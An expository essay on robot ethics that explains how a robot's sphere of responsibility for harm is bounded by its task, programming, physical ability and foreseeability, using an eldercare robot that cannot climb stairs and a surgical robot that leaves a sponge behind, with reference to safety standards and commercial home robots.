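# A Robot's Sphere of Responsibility for Harm, and How Foreseeability Limits It

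## What it means to call a robot responsible for a harm

A robot's sphere of responsibility is the set of harms that people expect a given robot, doing a given task in a given setting, to avoid causing or to prevent. The idea belongs to machine ethics, the study of the moral rules that engineers might build into machines that act without constant supervision. It is widely accepted that a robot working among people should do no harm, but a programmer cannot implement that rule without first deciding which harms are the robot's concern. A hospital robot that carries medicines between wards might run over a visitor's foot. It might also delay a nurse in a corridor, so that she reaches a patient only after the patient has fallen. If the rule covers every injury to which the robot's movements contribute in some way, the safest course is not to use the robot at all, which leaves the medicines undelivered.

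Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, proposed the sphere of responsibility as the boundary that this instruction lacks. They write mainly about health care, where robots may come to assist in surgery, look after elderly people at home or search for survivors. They loosely define a robot as a computer system that can move around, gather information from its surroundings, communicate with people in words, and carry out tasks in unfamiliar settings without complete outside control.

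Hutler and colleagues divide robot ethics into two parts. The ethics *of* robots concerns how people ought to develop these machines and what they ought to use them for, the same sort of questions that gene editing and nuclear weapons raise. The ethics *for* robots concerns the rules that should govern a robot's own behaviour when no person is directing or checking it. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are an example of such rules. Hutler and colleagues want rules suited to the robots that engineers can build now or soon, whose abilities fall well short of an adult's. They deny that engineers can produce such rules by copying human morality into a machine.

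### "Do no harm" and its missing boundary

Hutler and colleagues take as their test case the least controversial rule they can find, the principle of nonmaleficence. Familiar from medicine as "first, do no harm", it requires an agent to avoid directly causing harm to people (and other relevant creatures) within a specified scope of responsibility. Unlike a calculation of the greatest total benefit, it forbids harming one person even to protect many, so a doctor may not kill one patient to save five. It also differs from beneficence, the duty to give aid, although Asimov's First Law combines the two. For example, a surgeon might be able to save a limb with a risky operation. Success would plainly benefit the patient, but failure might injure them, and Hutler and colleagues think that nonmaleficence counts against operating. Nonmaleficence is only a minimum requirement, and the surgeon has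 other principles to weigh as well.

Most of the difficulty comes from the words "within a specified scope". A doctor's profession sets that scope, but a robot's designers have to define it explicitly. Hutler and colleagues call this the conceptual challenge and expect it to lead to three others. The technical challenge is to catalogue the harms to which people are vulnerable in a form that software can use. The moral challenge is that what counts as a harm in one context may not count in another. A surgical robot has to treat the incision as part of the operation and a nicked artery as an injury. A household robot may have to stop a small child from swallowing a button but leave a competent adult free to take a risk. The last challenge is political, since they think democratic institutions, not engineers, should decide some trade-offs, such as the one between facial recognition and privacy.

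A robot's sphere of responsibility has four limits. The first is the robot's task. If its job is to remind a patient to take pills, missed doses fall within its sphere but faulty wiring does not. The second is its programming, since a robot without software to recognise choking cannot respond to it. The third is its physical ability, such as whether an eldercare robot can climb stairs. The fourth is foreseeability, a restriction that Hutler and colleagues borrow from accident law, which means the sphere includes only causal chains that someone could reasonably foresee. The sphere also includes some failures to act, such as leaving a surgical sponge in a patient.

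The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats defining a person's sphere of responsibility as an everyday question, separate from the debate over free will. A designer can therefore decide what a robot is responsible for without first settling whether a robot could ever choose freely.

### The comparison with a trained dog

Hutler and colleagues discuss semi-autonomous robots, which can pursue tasks in new settings without complete oversight but lack an adult's moral judgment. Three of the same team, Rieder, Hutler and Mathews (2020), had already worked out this starting point in *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Human Needs*. They complained that much writing on AI ethics imagines machines with human-level autonomy and then asks which moral theory to teach them, as if they were children. They looked instead at beings that already have partial autonomy, including animals and humans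 whose capacities are still developing or have diminished. They concluded that designers should give semi-autonomous machines principles and restrictions that protect human interests, but that such a one-sided arrangement is permissible only so long as developers do not aim at human-level autonomy.

Nobody expects a search-and-rescue dog, for example, to choose between a casualty with the better chance of surviving the night and one with more years of life ahead. A trainer could perhaps teach it a proxy, such as going to children before adults, but people still judge whom to save. Parents teach children morality through examples and hope they will one day work out the general rule. Children are a poor model for robots because a robot that learns from the same examples may extract a rule that suits humans but not robots. Hutler and colleagues illustrate this with a case from Susan Leigh Anderson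 and Michael Anderson, two pioneers of machine ethics. A human care worker may be right to challenge a patient's decision if the patient did not make it fully autonomously, but it does not follow that a robot should assess the patient's autonomy, let alone challenge it.

This comparison is partly out of date. In 2023 Hutler and colleagues doubted that robots had a more sophisticated sense of what matters morally than dogs have, but a robot connected to a current language model can at least produce a competent discussion of triage. Still, the case for treating robots more like dogs than like colleagues has always depended both on robots' limited ability to reason and on what people mean by "responsible", a word with several meanings.

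### Causes, tasks, blame and liability

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed the different senses of "responsible" with a story about a ship's captain, which Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reprints in full. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He drank himself senseless every night of the ship's final voyage, and so he was responsible for its sinking. He insisted that exceptional winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he remains morally responsible for many deaths.

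When the captain says the storms were responsible, he is using the word in its causal sense, which requires neither a mind nor a fault. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which reworks Hart's list for machines, sets a low bar for this sense. Something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Suppose a storm and a drunken captain were together enough to sink the ship, but neither would have been enough alone. Both are then causes, regardless of which was more important.

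The captain's responsibility for his passengers is role responsibility, meaning the tasks and duties that come with a position. It concerns what ought to happen in the future, and often results more than effort. In *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, Adams (2014) says the captain's responsibility is to get the people on board safely to their destination, not just to try. This focus on results suits robots rather well, because a designer can specify a result without having to decide whether a machine can try.

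According to Porter and colleagues, a person deserves moral blame for a harm only if they were a cause of it, could have chosen not to be, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. Legal liability exposes someone to punishment or a claim for compensation, and its conditions vary. Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care, but strict liability does not. In Johnson's example, a company must pay for harm from a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe.

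*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses a laboratory accident to show that a person can be responsible for a harm in one sense but not in another. A careful scientist gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of poison, which kills several colleagues. She caused the deaths, but nobody blames her for the stumble. She would be to blame if she had dropped the tube on purpose. In either case she had a duty, as the person in charge of the tubes, to check them for cracks. The chapter holds that role responsibility always brings moral responsibility with it, since a scientist who neglects her duty becomes open to disapproval. That seems right for people but needs amending for robots, and Porter and colleagues do this by dividing role responsibility into tasks, moral duties and legal duties. In their framework, an AI system can have tasks but not moral or legal duties,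 and it can be neither blameworthy nor liable.

Hutler and colleagues use "robot responsibility" as an "inelegant shorthand" for a thin kind of responsibility. It covers only the things for which the robot is causally responsible, without the anger, apology and repair that attach to responsibility among people. The robot's task determines which harms it is responsible for avoiding, so the term combines the causal sense of responsibility with the task part of the role sense. Causation alone would not be enough, because storms also cause harm and nobody assigns them a sphere of responsibility. Porter and colleagues similarly describe role responsibility as a responsibility to be the cause of certain things. They also hold that a role should be within the practical reach of whoever has it, which amounts to the same limits on ability and physical capacity, derived from a different argument.

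Philosophers give different reasons for not blaming robots, and a change in technology could undermine one reason without undermining another. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does, and add that no legal system recognises one as a legal person. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that blame makes sense only if whoever is blamed can feel its effect. Even that is not sufficient, because dogs feel pain and nobody holds a dog responsible when its tail tips over a vase. The chapter leaves open whether machines might one day feel something.

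In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Gardner (2008) holds that basic responsibility is the ability to explain oneself by giving reasons, as a justification or an excuse. The reasons may be bad as long as they are intelligible. This account is in some tension with the wish of Hutler and colleagues, near the end of their paper, that robots should be able to explain their decisions. A physical therapy robot, for example, should be able to report that it held back to avoid breaking a bone. That report alone probably does not mean that the robot answers for itself in Gardner's sense, because he distinguishes giving one's reasons from citing the causes of one's behaviour, and a report that helps a technician correct the programming could be entirely causal. Fluent machines will make this distinction harder to draw, but Hutler and colleagues do not need it to be sharp. They want the explanations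 so that people can understand a failure, update the software and satisfy themselves that nobody designed the robot to cause the harm.

Blame and liability therefore stay with people and institutions, and an inquiry into a harm has to look beyond the machine. Porter and colleagues warn that talk of transferring moral duties to an AI system can help a company avoid its own. They also warn against putting all the blame on the nearest human operator, who may have lacked the time or information to prevent the accident. It is disputed whether some accidents leave nobody to blame, a problem known as the responsibility gap, but developers' duties are much less in doubt. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, these duties are, if anything, heavier for autonomous systems, because developers often cannot predict exactly what such a system will do.

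### The Partnership Principle

Under Hutler and colleagues' Partnership Principle, a person may not partner with an autonomous robot on a task unless they know or reasonably believe that the robot will not violate the moral, ethical or legal obligations that bind the person. Hutler and colleagues derive the robot's "do no harm" rule from this principle. A nurse, for example, has a duty not to harm patients. If she hands a task to a robot that might harm them, she can keep her duty only if she has good grounds to think that the robot's programming respects it.

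Hutler and colleagues offer one practical argument and one moral argument. The practical argument adapts Immanuel Kant's story of the murderer at the door. A servant tries to protect the owner of the house by lying to the murderer, saying that the owner is out. Meanwhile the owner, hearing the murderer arrive, slips out at the back, where the murderer catches him. Kant used the story to argue against lying. Hutler and colleagues read it as a failure of coordination, which is more likely when partners follow different rules and so mispredict each other. The argument supports somewhat less than the principle requires, because partners need to be able to predict one another, and sharing a set of rules is only one way to make that possible. An owner who knew that his servant always told the truth could have planned around it, even if he strongly disagreed with the policy.

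The moral argument is the stronger of the two. People should not escape responsibility for a wrong by handing the work to a subordinate who does not share their scruples, and likewise they should not build robots to do what they would refuse to do themselves. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) supports this with the case of an adult who robs a bank together with a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but responsibility falls on the adult, who started the robbery and supervises it. Nyholm sees automated cars and military robots similarly, as partners that pursue goals set by people and act under those people's authority.

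Hutler and colleagues test the principle on two small accidents rather than treating it as an axiom. In the first, Atticus's vacuum robot bumps into Betty's toe. He has an obligation not to kick her toe, but he arguably does not breach it when the robot bumps her, at least partly because the physical harm is so slight. If his automated car runs over her foot, however, he cannot plausibly deny fault on the grounds that the car followed different ethical rules. He is responsible, at least morally, unless he could reasonably believe that the car was programmed to follow the same moral principles that would govern his own driving. Hutler and colleagues admit that this may be a very high bar.

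This contrast depends largely on how severe the harm is, and severity depends on who is in the way. A bump that merely annoys Betty could injure an elderly shopper if a supermarket's cleaning robot knocked away her walking frame. The foot injury also shows why a harm can fall within the robot's sphere of responsibility while a person is accountable for it too. Avoiding pedestrians' feet is part of the car's task, so the car is robot-responsible for the injury and its engineers should design against it, but Atticus owes Betty no less as a result.

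Atticus may not be the only one who owes it. Nyholm looks first to the driver when the driver supervises the car and can take over, and mainly to the engineers when the manufacturer monitors the car's performance and keeps updating its software. Many cars fit both descriptions, with the owner choosing the destination and the company determining how the car gets there. Nyholm asks who can stop the car, who is best placed to observe its behaviour and who understands how it works, but he does not attempt a general formula for dividing responsibility between them.

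## The eldercare robot that cannot climb stairs

Hutler and colleagues use the example of an eldercare robot that cannot climb stairs to show how a robot's abilities limit its sphere of responsibility. They write that the robot cannot be responsible for preventing harm to people on the second floor, but may be responsible for calling 911 if it can perceive harm there.

The example depends on separating the harms that one accident can involve. Suppose the resident falls in her upstairs bedroom and breaks a hip while the robot is in the kitchen. The robot could not have reached her, so the broken hip is outside its sphere. But if she cannot get up, she may lie on the floor for hours, in pain and getting cold. The robot can shorten that time by telephoning for help, even though it cannot climb the stairs.

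Hutler and colleagues say only that the robot "may" be responsible for calling for help, and they later leave open whether an eldercare robot should have this responsibility in an emergency. Caution is reasonable because a robot that calls an ambulance whenever something heavy hits the floor upstairs will waste the crew's time, and the resident will probably switch it off. Hutler and colleagues also allow a robot to hand a decision to a person, so a call to a neighbour or a staffed monitoring centre might be enough. The designers have to decide which call suits the task.

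### Changing one fact at a time

The table starts from the original example, in which the robot hears the fall, can recognise it and can use a telephone. Each later row changes one fact.

| Changed fact | What decides the case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Physical ability, then task | Preventing the fall is outside the robot's sphere; calling for help may be inside it |
| The robot cannot hear the fall | Physical ability | Calling for help is outside, unless the robot has other evidence |
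| The robot hears the fall but has no software to interpret the sound | Programming | Calling for help is outside |
| The robot left a laundry basket on the bottom step, and the resident trips over it | Foreseeability | The injury is inside |
| The company sold the robot as a whole-house fall monitor | Task | Calling for help is clearly inside |
| A competent resident ignores the robot's warning, climbs the stairs and falls | Respect for her choice, which is not one of the four limits | The fall is probably outside; calling for help may still be inside |

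A robot that cannot hear a fall may still have other evidence of an accident. If it gives the resident her pills at eight every morning and she has not come down by ten, her absence is evidence that something is wrong, and noticing a missed dose is already part of the robot's task. In *Avoiding Improper Treatment of Persons with Dementia by Care Robots*, Cooney, Pashami and colleagues (2020) suggested that sensors around a home could show immediately that a person with dementia had become injured or cold. They proposed the sensors as an independent check on the robot, but a robot could also receive their signals. Its physical limits would then depend as much on the devices the family had installed upstairs as on its own body.

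A microphone that picks up the thud does not help the resident if the software cannot tell a fallen person from a fallen suitcase. But the designers might be able to add a fall detector with a software update, which could not give the robot legs. The update would expand the robot's sphere of responsibility without visibly changing the machine. The designers would also find it harder to justify the missing detector because they have already paid for the microphone.

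The robot is responsible, though, if it leaves a laundry basket on the bottom step, which it can reach, and the resident trips over it on her way down in the morning and breaks her wrist. It still could not have caught her, but it could have put the basket on a table. The other limits do not exclude this injury, because carrying laundry is the robot's task and it had somewhere else to put the basket. Foreseeability therefore decides the case, and anyone who has lived with stairs knows that people trip over things left on them.

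The programming limit should not exclude her injury as it excluded the unrecognised thud, even though this robot has no software for recognising tripping hazards. The robot that could not interpret the thud had no useful action available, whereas the robot with the basket could always avoid putting anything down near the stairs. A designer can impose that restriction with a map of the house and no model of tripping. Limits on ability should therefore count for much less when a robot causes a harm than when it fails to prevent one. Hutler and colleagues do not say this about the stairs example, but it fits their principle of nonmaleficence, which gives more weight to causing harm than to allowing it.

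Selling the robot as a whole-house fall monitor changes its task but not its abilities, since it could already hear this fall in the original example. With the new task, the "may" in Hutler and colleagues' example becomes something close to "must". Calling for help after a fall is useful but outside a pill-reminder robot's job, whereas a fall monitor that doesn't call has failed at its job. The robot cannot detect a fall in a room beyond its microphone's range, so that fall is outside its sphere of responsibility, even though the buyer paid for detection throughout the house. The company is responsible for that gap because it described the task and could have tested the range.

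*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 248 publications. It lists several hazards, including a decline in the quality of care when people give robots tasks they cannot yet do well or were not designed to do. The review collects arguments and does not measure outcomes, so it cannot show how often this happens.

### When a competent adult takes the risk

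If a competent resident hears the robot's warning and climbs anyway, none of the four limits clearly excludes her fall. Keeping her safe is the robot's task, the software recognised the danger, and the fall was foreseeable enough for the robot to warn her. The robot could also have prevented it without climbing, by parking across the bottom of the staircase. Hutler and colleagues exclude such harms for a moral reason. People should be able to make their own decisions and take responsibility for them, so a robot may not be responsible for harm that results from a competent adult's risky behaviour. This amounts to a fifth limit, which designers cannot derive from a list of the robot's abilities.

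The resident's decision covers only the risk she chose to take. She accepted some chance of falling, but she did not agree to lie on the landing until morning. If she falls, the robot should still call someone unless she has refused that help too. Her decision also counts for less if the warning was poor. A warning repeated every time she approaches the stairs gives her no useful information, while a report of loose carpet on the fourth step lets her judge the danger herself.

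A robot can detect a fall more easily than it can tell whether a person is competent to make her own decisions. Cooney and colleagues point out that keeping a person with dementia healthy could mean forbidding many of that person's own choices, and they compare the result to Nurse Ratched, the controlling nurse in *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*. The robot cannot always settle the matter by asking, because someone with dementia may not remember, know or be able to explain the answer. The practical alternative is for a clinician, the resident and her family to decide together in advance which risks she may take, and to revisit the decision as her condition changes. The robot then applies the setting they chose, and they are responsible if they chose badly.

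### Does inability limit responsibility?

The principle that "ought implies can", usually credited to Kant, holds that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. The robot cannot climb stairs, so by this principle it has no duty to climb them. But people can be at fault for their own inability. Hart's drunken captain could not steer his ship through the storm when it arrived, yet he is at fault because he could have stayed sober. Unlike the captain, the robot did not cause its own inability. Its designers did, perhaps for good reasons, when they could have chosen otherwise. "Ought implies can" therefore limits what people can expect of the robot without excusing its designers.

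Herstein (2010), in *Responsibility in Negligence*, argues that it is a mistake to understand the duty of care in negligence law as a duty to try. A carer with a broken leg could fulfil a duty to try by attempting to climb the stairs, even if she failed. If Herstein is right, a designer who sincerely tried to build a reliable fall detector may still have been negligent.

The legal philosophers Tony Honoré and Stephen Perry specify more precisely which abilities matter. Both write about outcome responsibility, which connects people with the results of their conduct even when they are not at fault. For Perry, it depends on whether the person had the capacity to foresee the outcome and to avoid it. Anyone can foresee that a frail person may fall upstairs, but the robot cannot prevent it. With the laundry basket, the harm is both foreseeable and avoidable. By the same test, the designers bear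 more responsibility than the robot for a fall upstairs, since they can foresee falls in general and can avoid some of the consequences by fitting a better microphone.

Honoré compares acting to placing bets. People take the credit when their actions turn out well, so it is fair that they bear the losses when their actions go badly, provided they are generally capable of winning. A robot gains nothing when it carries the laundry safely. The company gets paid for the robot, and the family may save the cost of a carer. Honoré wrote about people, but if his reasoning is sound, the losses should fall on whoever benefits from the robot, not on the robot itself.

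Neither account specifies how reliable an ability has to be. The philosopher Joseph Raz addressed this with his idea of a "domain of secure competence", roughly the things a person can count on doing when they try. Greenberg's *What does it say about me* reports Raz's view that people are responsible for what results when their powers of rational agency work, or fail to work, within that domain. A practised cook who drops a pan of hot oil is responsible for dropping it, even though she did not mean to and had no control over the slip.

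A robot has no powers of rational agency in Raz's sense, but his idea of a reliable range is still useful. Suppose a robot recognises 95 of every 100 falls on the ground floor. When it misses one, its maker could say that the robot was evidently unable to recognise *that* fall, and could say the same about every other miss. Under Raz's idea, this excuse fails because the robot can reliably recognise falls on the ground floor. A miss there is a malfunction and belongs in the robot's sphere, whereas a failure to climb the stairs does not, because climbing them was never within its range.

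Raz's idea gives a worse result for unreliable machines. A robot that recognises only half of all falls is not securely competent at recognising them, so its misses would be outside its sphere of responsibility. A maker could then reduce a robot's responsibility by making it less reliable. It would be better to judge the robot by the reliability its task requires, even if it has never achieved it.

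### Leaving out a sensor

If inability limits responsibility, a maker can shrink a robot's sphere on purpose. A company that fears complaints about missed falls could remove the microphone, and the robot would no longer be responsible for falls it would have heard. The company would save money, and the robot would violate "do no harm" less often. This is the most serious objection to defining the sphere by what the robot can do. It applies to most of the harms that people buy an eldercare robot to prevent, but not to every harm. A robot without a microphone would still be responsible for leaving laundry where someone could trip over it.

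One reply is that the duty passes to the designer or to the deployer, the person or institution that puts the robot to work. For example, a nurse on night duty in a care home must respond when residents fall. Under the Partnership Principle, she may not hand the night watch to a robot that cannot hear the bedrooms. Removing the microphone made the robot unfit for that task, and she still has a duty to respond to falls.

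Hutler and colleagues also suggest a stricter standard, under which the robot itself may be responsible for failing to recognise and report facts that "would or should" raise concerns about a patient's mental health. The word "should" means that the standard depends on what the robot's task requires, regardless of what its maker chose to install.

The reply works well for the nurse because she already had a duty when the robot arrived, but it works less well for a widow who lives alone. Nobody had a duty to listen for the widow at night, so there was no duty to pass on to the robot. If she buys a companion robot without a microphone, the manufacturer has not wronged her merely by leaving it out, just as a kettle manufacturer does not wrong her by leaving out a fall alarm.

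The maker also writes the task description, so it can narrow the task as it cuts back the sensors. Suppose the company sells its deaf robot as a companion and never mentions falls, but its advertisements show frail people living alone. The widow's daughter, who used to call every night, stops calling because she assumes the robot will notice if anything is wrong. Her mother is now less safe, although the company promised nothing and the robot works as designed. Cooney and colleagues warn that people tend to expect too much of human-like robots and could give them roles they cannot yet handle. Leineweber and colleagues list growing dependence on technology as a hazard, with serious difficulties when a robot malfunctions, but the daughter's mistake would cause the same trouble without a malfunction.

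Professional caregivers may be more wary. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with mobility. They were generally positive, particularly about logistical and physically demanding work, but they worried about dependability and wanted human oversight. This is some evidence that a deployer would not leave a robot in sole charge. However, it is difficult to infer from an online survey about types of robot how closely caregivers would supervise a machine that had worked without trouble for six months.

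Cooney and colleagues propose that suppliers declare what tests they have carried out and disclose relevant concerns to caregivers and people with dementia, much as toy boxes carry warnings. If the supplier had said plainly that the robot cannot detect falls, the daughter would probably have kept telephoning. A warning would be less help to a resident who cannot remember it, and a company might come to rely on warnings where it could have fitted a sensor.

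A company that leaves out a sensor is not necessarily avoiding responsibility. A microphone that can detect a fall in the bedroom also picks up everything else there, and a competent resident may reasonably prefer privacy to getting an ambulance sooner. Whether the omission was acceptable depends on whether the task needed the sensor, as the company presented the task and as an ordinary buyer would understand it, and on whether the buyer knew the sensor was missing. The robot's sphere of responsibility is not enough to settle these questions, which depend partly on the law on manufacturers' liability for defects.

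### The limits of the machinery

Safety engineers similarly define a machine's limits before they assess its dangers. ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2010), includes a clause on the "limits of machinery", with separate headings for use, space and time. Use limits cover the machine's purpose, its users and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Space limits cover where the machine moves and how much room people need around it. Time limits cover matters such as how long its parts will last.

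A draft revision, which Certifico reproduces in *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), went to a twelve-week ballot on 20 July 2026. It defines risk analysis as specifying the machine's limits, identifying its hazards and estimating the risks. An engineer might specify that the stairs robot carries laundry and pills for a frail resident, moves around the ground floor and can reach the bottom step, and will need a new battery after a few years. With those limits written down, she would have a good chance of noticing the danger of a basket on the bottom step.

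She would be much less likely to notice the fall that nobody hears. The draft defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and gives examples such as moving parts, electric arcs and crushing. A slippery upstairs bathroom is also a potential source of harm, but it is not a hazard of the robot. The method therefore mainly covers harms that the machine causes, while Hutler and colleagues also want to include some that it fails to prevent. The draft also counts only physical injury or damage to health as harm, whereas Hutler and colleagues include financial, emotional and reputational harm as well.

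The draft divides responsibility between people more explicitly than the philosophers do. It distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer has acted from the risk that remains after the user has acted as well. A user who makes a safety-relevant change to a machine can count as its designer. The draft also adds a reference to artificial intelligence whose behaviour evolves by itself. Such behaviour is a difficulty for any method that begins by fixing the machine's limits, because a robot that learns to open the stair gate no longer has the space limits that the engineer assessed.

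More specific rules for robots in homes come from ISO 13482, first published in 2014. DIN's *Robotics*, a project page from the German standards body, shows that the first edition covered "personal care robots" and the second will cover "service robots". In June 2026 ISO listed the second edition, which would replace the 2014 text, as a final draft in the approval phase. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), places its requirements on the manufacturer and the supplier. It excludes medical devices, toys, robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, and cleaning robots that have their own standards.

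Several clauses of the 2024 draft are relevant to the stairs robot, including those on instability during travel, while carrying loads and after a collision, and those on navigation and the robot's "autonomous decisions and actions". For most hazards, the draft puts safe design first, followed by safeguards and then information for users. For the laundry basket, a designer might first give the robot a fixed drop-off point away from the stairs, then add a sensor that detects the bottom step, and finally put a warning in the manual. According to a footnote, anyone using the standard distances for protecting people from machinery should consider whether they suit the robot's intended users, especially elderly people and children. A distance that gives a factory worker time to step aside may be too short for someone with a walking frame.

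The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 63310, *Functional performance criteria for AAL robots used in connected home environment* (2025), covers the robot's usefulness as a carer. AAL stands for "active assisted living", which means technology that helps people, often elderly, to live independently. The standard's headings include the care recipient's level of independence, monitoring by vision, hearing, touch and smell, reminders and emergency alarms, and training for users. These match the variants of the stairs example quite closely. A designer could use the heading on hearing to ask whether the robot can detect a fall, and the one on independence to ask how much risk the resident should be free to take.

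IEC 63310 does not apply to robots used for medical purposes, and it does not cover safety requirements, so the harms in the stairs example fall under different standards. ISO 13482 applies if the robot knocks the resident over. If she falls by herself and the robot fails to raise the alarm, the failure is mainly a performance issue under IEC 63310, although she may be hurt just as badly. A manufacturer could therefore do well on the safety standard with a robot that fails to get help in an emergency.

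### What makers say their robots will not do

Some makers of home robots publish their robots' limits in enough detail to test these ideas. eufy's *Is the S1 robot safe to run on uneven surfaces* (2025) describes a robot vacuum cleaner with six sensors underneath that detect drops of 11.5 centimetres or more, which is enough for an ordinary staircase. For lower steps and ledges, the company recommends that owners mark "no-go" zones or virtual walls in advance. The robot is therefore responsible for avoiding deep drops, and the owner for keeping it away from shallow ones. This division is clear to anyone who has read the support page, but someone standing below a ten-centimetre step when the robot comes over it may not have read it.

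NEO, a humanoid robot from 1X, is meant for a wider range of tasks. eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help* reported that 1X opened preorders on 28 October 2025, with a $499 monthly subscription as an alternative to buying the robot, and that NEO still relied on remote human operators for complex tasks. According to Fortune (2025), NEO sometimes fell over, and it did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. For jobs such as vacuuming or cleaning a bathroom, the owner had to let a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset control the robot and see through its cameras. These reports are a year old, and 1X said that NEO would keep learning from its jobs, so its abilities have probably changed since.

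Remote control makes it harder to define a single sphere of responsibility for a robot. While an employee is operating NEO, its programming matters much less, because the employee can see a basket on the stairs and recognise the danger. When the employee disconnects, NEO relies on its software alone. A resident who watched NEO tidy the hallway sensibly in the afternoon might reasonably expect it to cope with an accident at night, without realising that a person had been controlling it. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has separate clauses for autonomous, semi-autonomous and manual modes, and a company that sells remote help should probably define the robot's sphere separately for each mode.

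The safety entries in 1X's specification for NEO mostly concern contact with people. They include a soft body, joints without pinch points and a limit on a measure of head injury. A family can use these entries to assess the harms that NEO might cause, but not to find out whether it would notice a fall in another room.

Robots that can climb at least some stairs are already on sale to the public, including Unitree's four-legged Go2, though it is not an eldercare robot. Standard tests for this ability are recent. DIN's *Robotics* (2026) lists an ISO standard for measuring the locomotion of legged service robots, published in July 2026. An eldercare robot that could climb would also need to recognise that the resident had fallen and know whether it was safe to lift her. Climbing would bring some second-floor harms within its sphere of responsibility, but the robot could also fall down the stairs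 onto someone below, a harm the original robot could not cause.

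## The surgical robot that leaves a sponge behind

An eldercare robot that fails to phone for help after a fall upstairs had no part in the fall. Hutler and colleagues judge a surgical robot more strictly. If it fails to remove a sponge from an incision and the patient gets an infection, they hold that the robot causes the infection rather than merely allowing it, because it had already taken on the task. More generally, they say that once a robot has begun to act or has taken on a task, failing to complete it is "arguably (in some cases)" a direct cause of harm.

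The classification matters because, if leaving the sponge counted only as allowing the infection, a robot might obey "do no harm" and still leave the sponge in place.

### How sponges get left behind

A surgical sponge is a piece of cotton, often gauze, that soaks up fluid or holds tissue aside during an operation. Tracking them is mainly a nurse's job. The case report *Retained intra-abdominal surgical sponge causing ileocolic fistula diagnosed by colonoscopy* puts the recommended minimum at three counts, before the operation, during it and after the surgeon closes the incision, with an X-ray if the counts do not match. Surgeons usually take the blame for the team's mistakes, although *Laparoscopic Retrieval of a 13-Year-Old Retained Iatrogenic Metallic Foreign Body* assigns responsibility to assistants and nurses too.

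*Retained surgical sponges* (Steelman, Shaw and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 319 cases reported between October 2012 and September 2017 to the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Staff had counted the sponges in 247 of these cases and recorded 199 of those counts as correct. A forgotten sponge is still unlikely after a correct count, since nearly all operations end without one, but counting clearly misses many of the sponges that are left behind. Most of the patients needed extra care or a longer stay, 47 suffered severe temporary harm, and one died.

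Many of these reports were voluntary, so they can't be used to calculate how often sponges get left behind. Steelman and colleagues cite an estimate of one forgotten object, of any kind, in every 5,500 operations. The rate varies a good deal by setting. *Retained sponge after abdominal surgery* (Chichom Mefire, Tchounzou and colleagues, 2009) reports one forgotten sponge for every 677 abdominal operations in Cameroon, mostly after emergencies, though it is based on only 14 patients.

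Some hospitals use sponges with radio tags, which staff can find by passing a wand over the patient. Steelman and colleagues calculate that correct use of this technology might have prevented up to 310 of the 319 cases. A hospital could reasonably assign a robot to scan for tagged sponges and remove them.

### Causing harm and allowing it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a pair of cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thinks that Jones behaves as badly as Smith, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die. Warren Quinn replied that it takes a stronger reason to justify doing harm than to justify allowing it, but that two people with no good reason may behave equally badly. Quinn's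 version suits robots because a designer needs to know which reasons would permit a harm rather than how wicked the robot is.

According to Philippa Foot, people do harm if they start a sequence of events that ends in harm, or keep one going that would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they remove a barrier to such a sequence or fail to step in.

Suppose the robot inserted the sponge. On Foot's account, it did harm because it started the sequence that led to the infection. But inserting the sponge was right at the time, and the failure to remove it came later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a woman poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn her victim in the afternoon. If she stays silent, she allows herself to have killed. Nathan Hanna's examples suggest that her duty to warn is stronger than an ordinary duty to help, since she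 should save her one victim before five drowning strangers. It is weaker than her duty not to kill, since she may not drive over an unconscious person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. Likewise, a robot should retrieve its own sponge before it assists at another operation, but it may not knock down a nurse to do so.

Now suppose the surgeon put the sponge in and the robot's job is to take it out. Foot would ordinarily class the robot's failure to do so as allowing harm. So would Quinn, who looks at whether someone's most direct contribution to a harm is an action or an inaction. Foot recognizes exceptions, though. An actor who fails to turn up for a performance generally spoils it, rather than just allowing it to be spoiled. This example helps Hutler and colleagues because the actor, unlike the many other people who weren't on stage, had a part to play.

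But a second robot in the same operating theatre also leaves the sponge behind. Its only job is to hold the camera, although it has a gripper and could have reached the sponge. If either robot had removed the sponge, the patient would not have got the infection. The first robot had taken on the task, which gives people a reason to pick out its omission from all the omissions that made a difference. It is harder to see how taking on the task could add a causal link.

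The argument is therefore slightly circular. "Do no harm" is supposed to explain why the robot must remove the sponge, but leaving the sponge counts as doing harm only because removing it was already the robot's job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if the definition of doing harm already contains a moral judgement, it becomes trivially true that doing harm is worse than allowing it. People do seem to classify cases this way. Cushman and colleagues found in experiments that moral judgements affect whether people describe conduct as doing or allowing. The circularity matters little to a designer, who can write sponge removal into the robot's task without settling what caused the harm.

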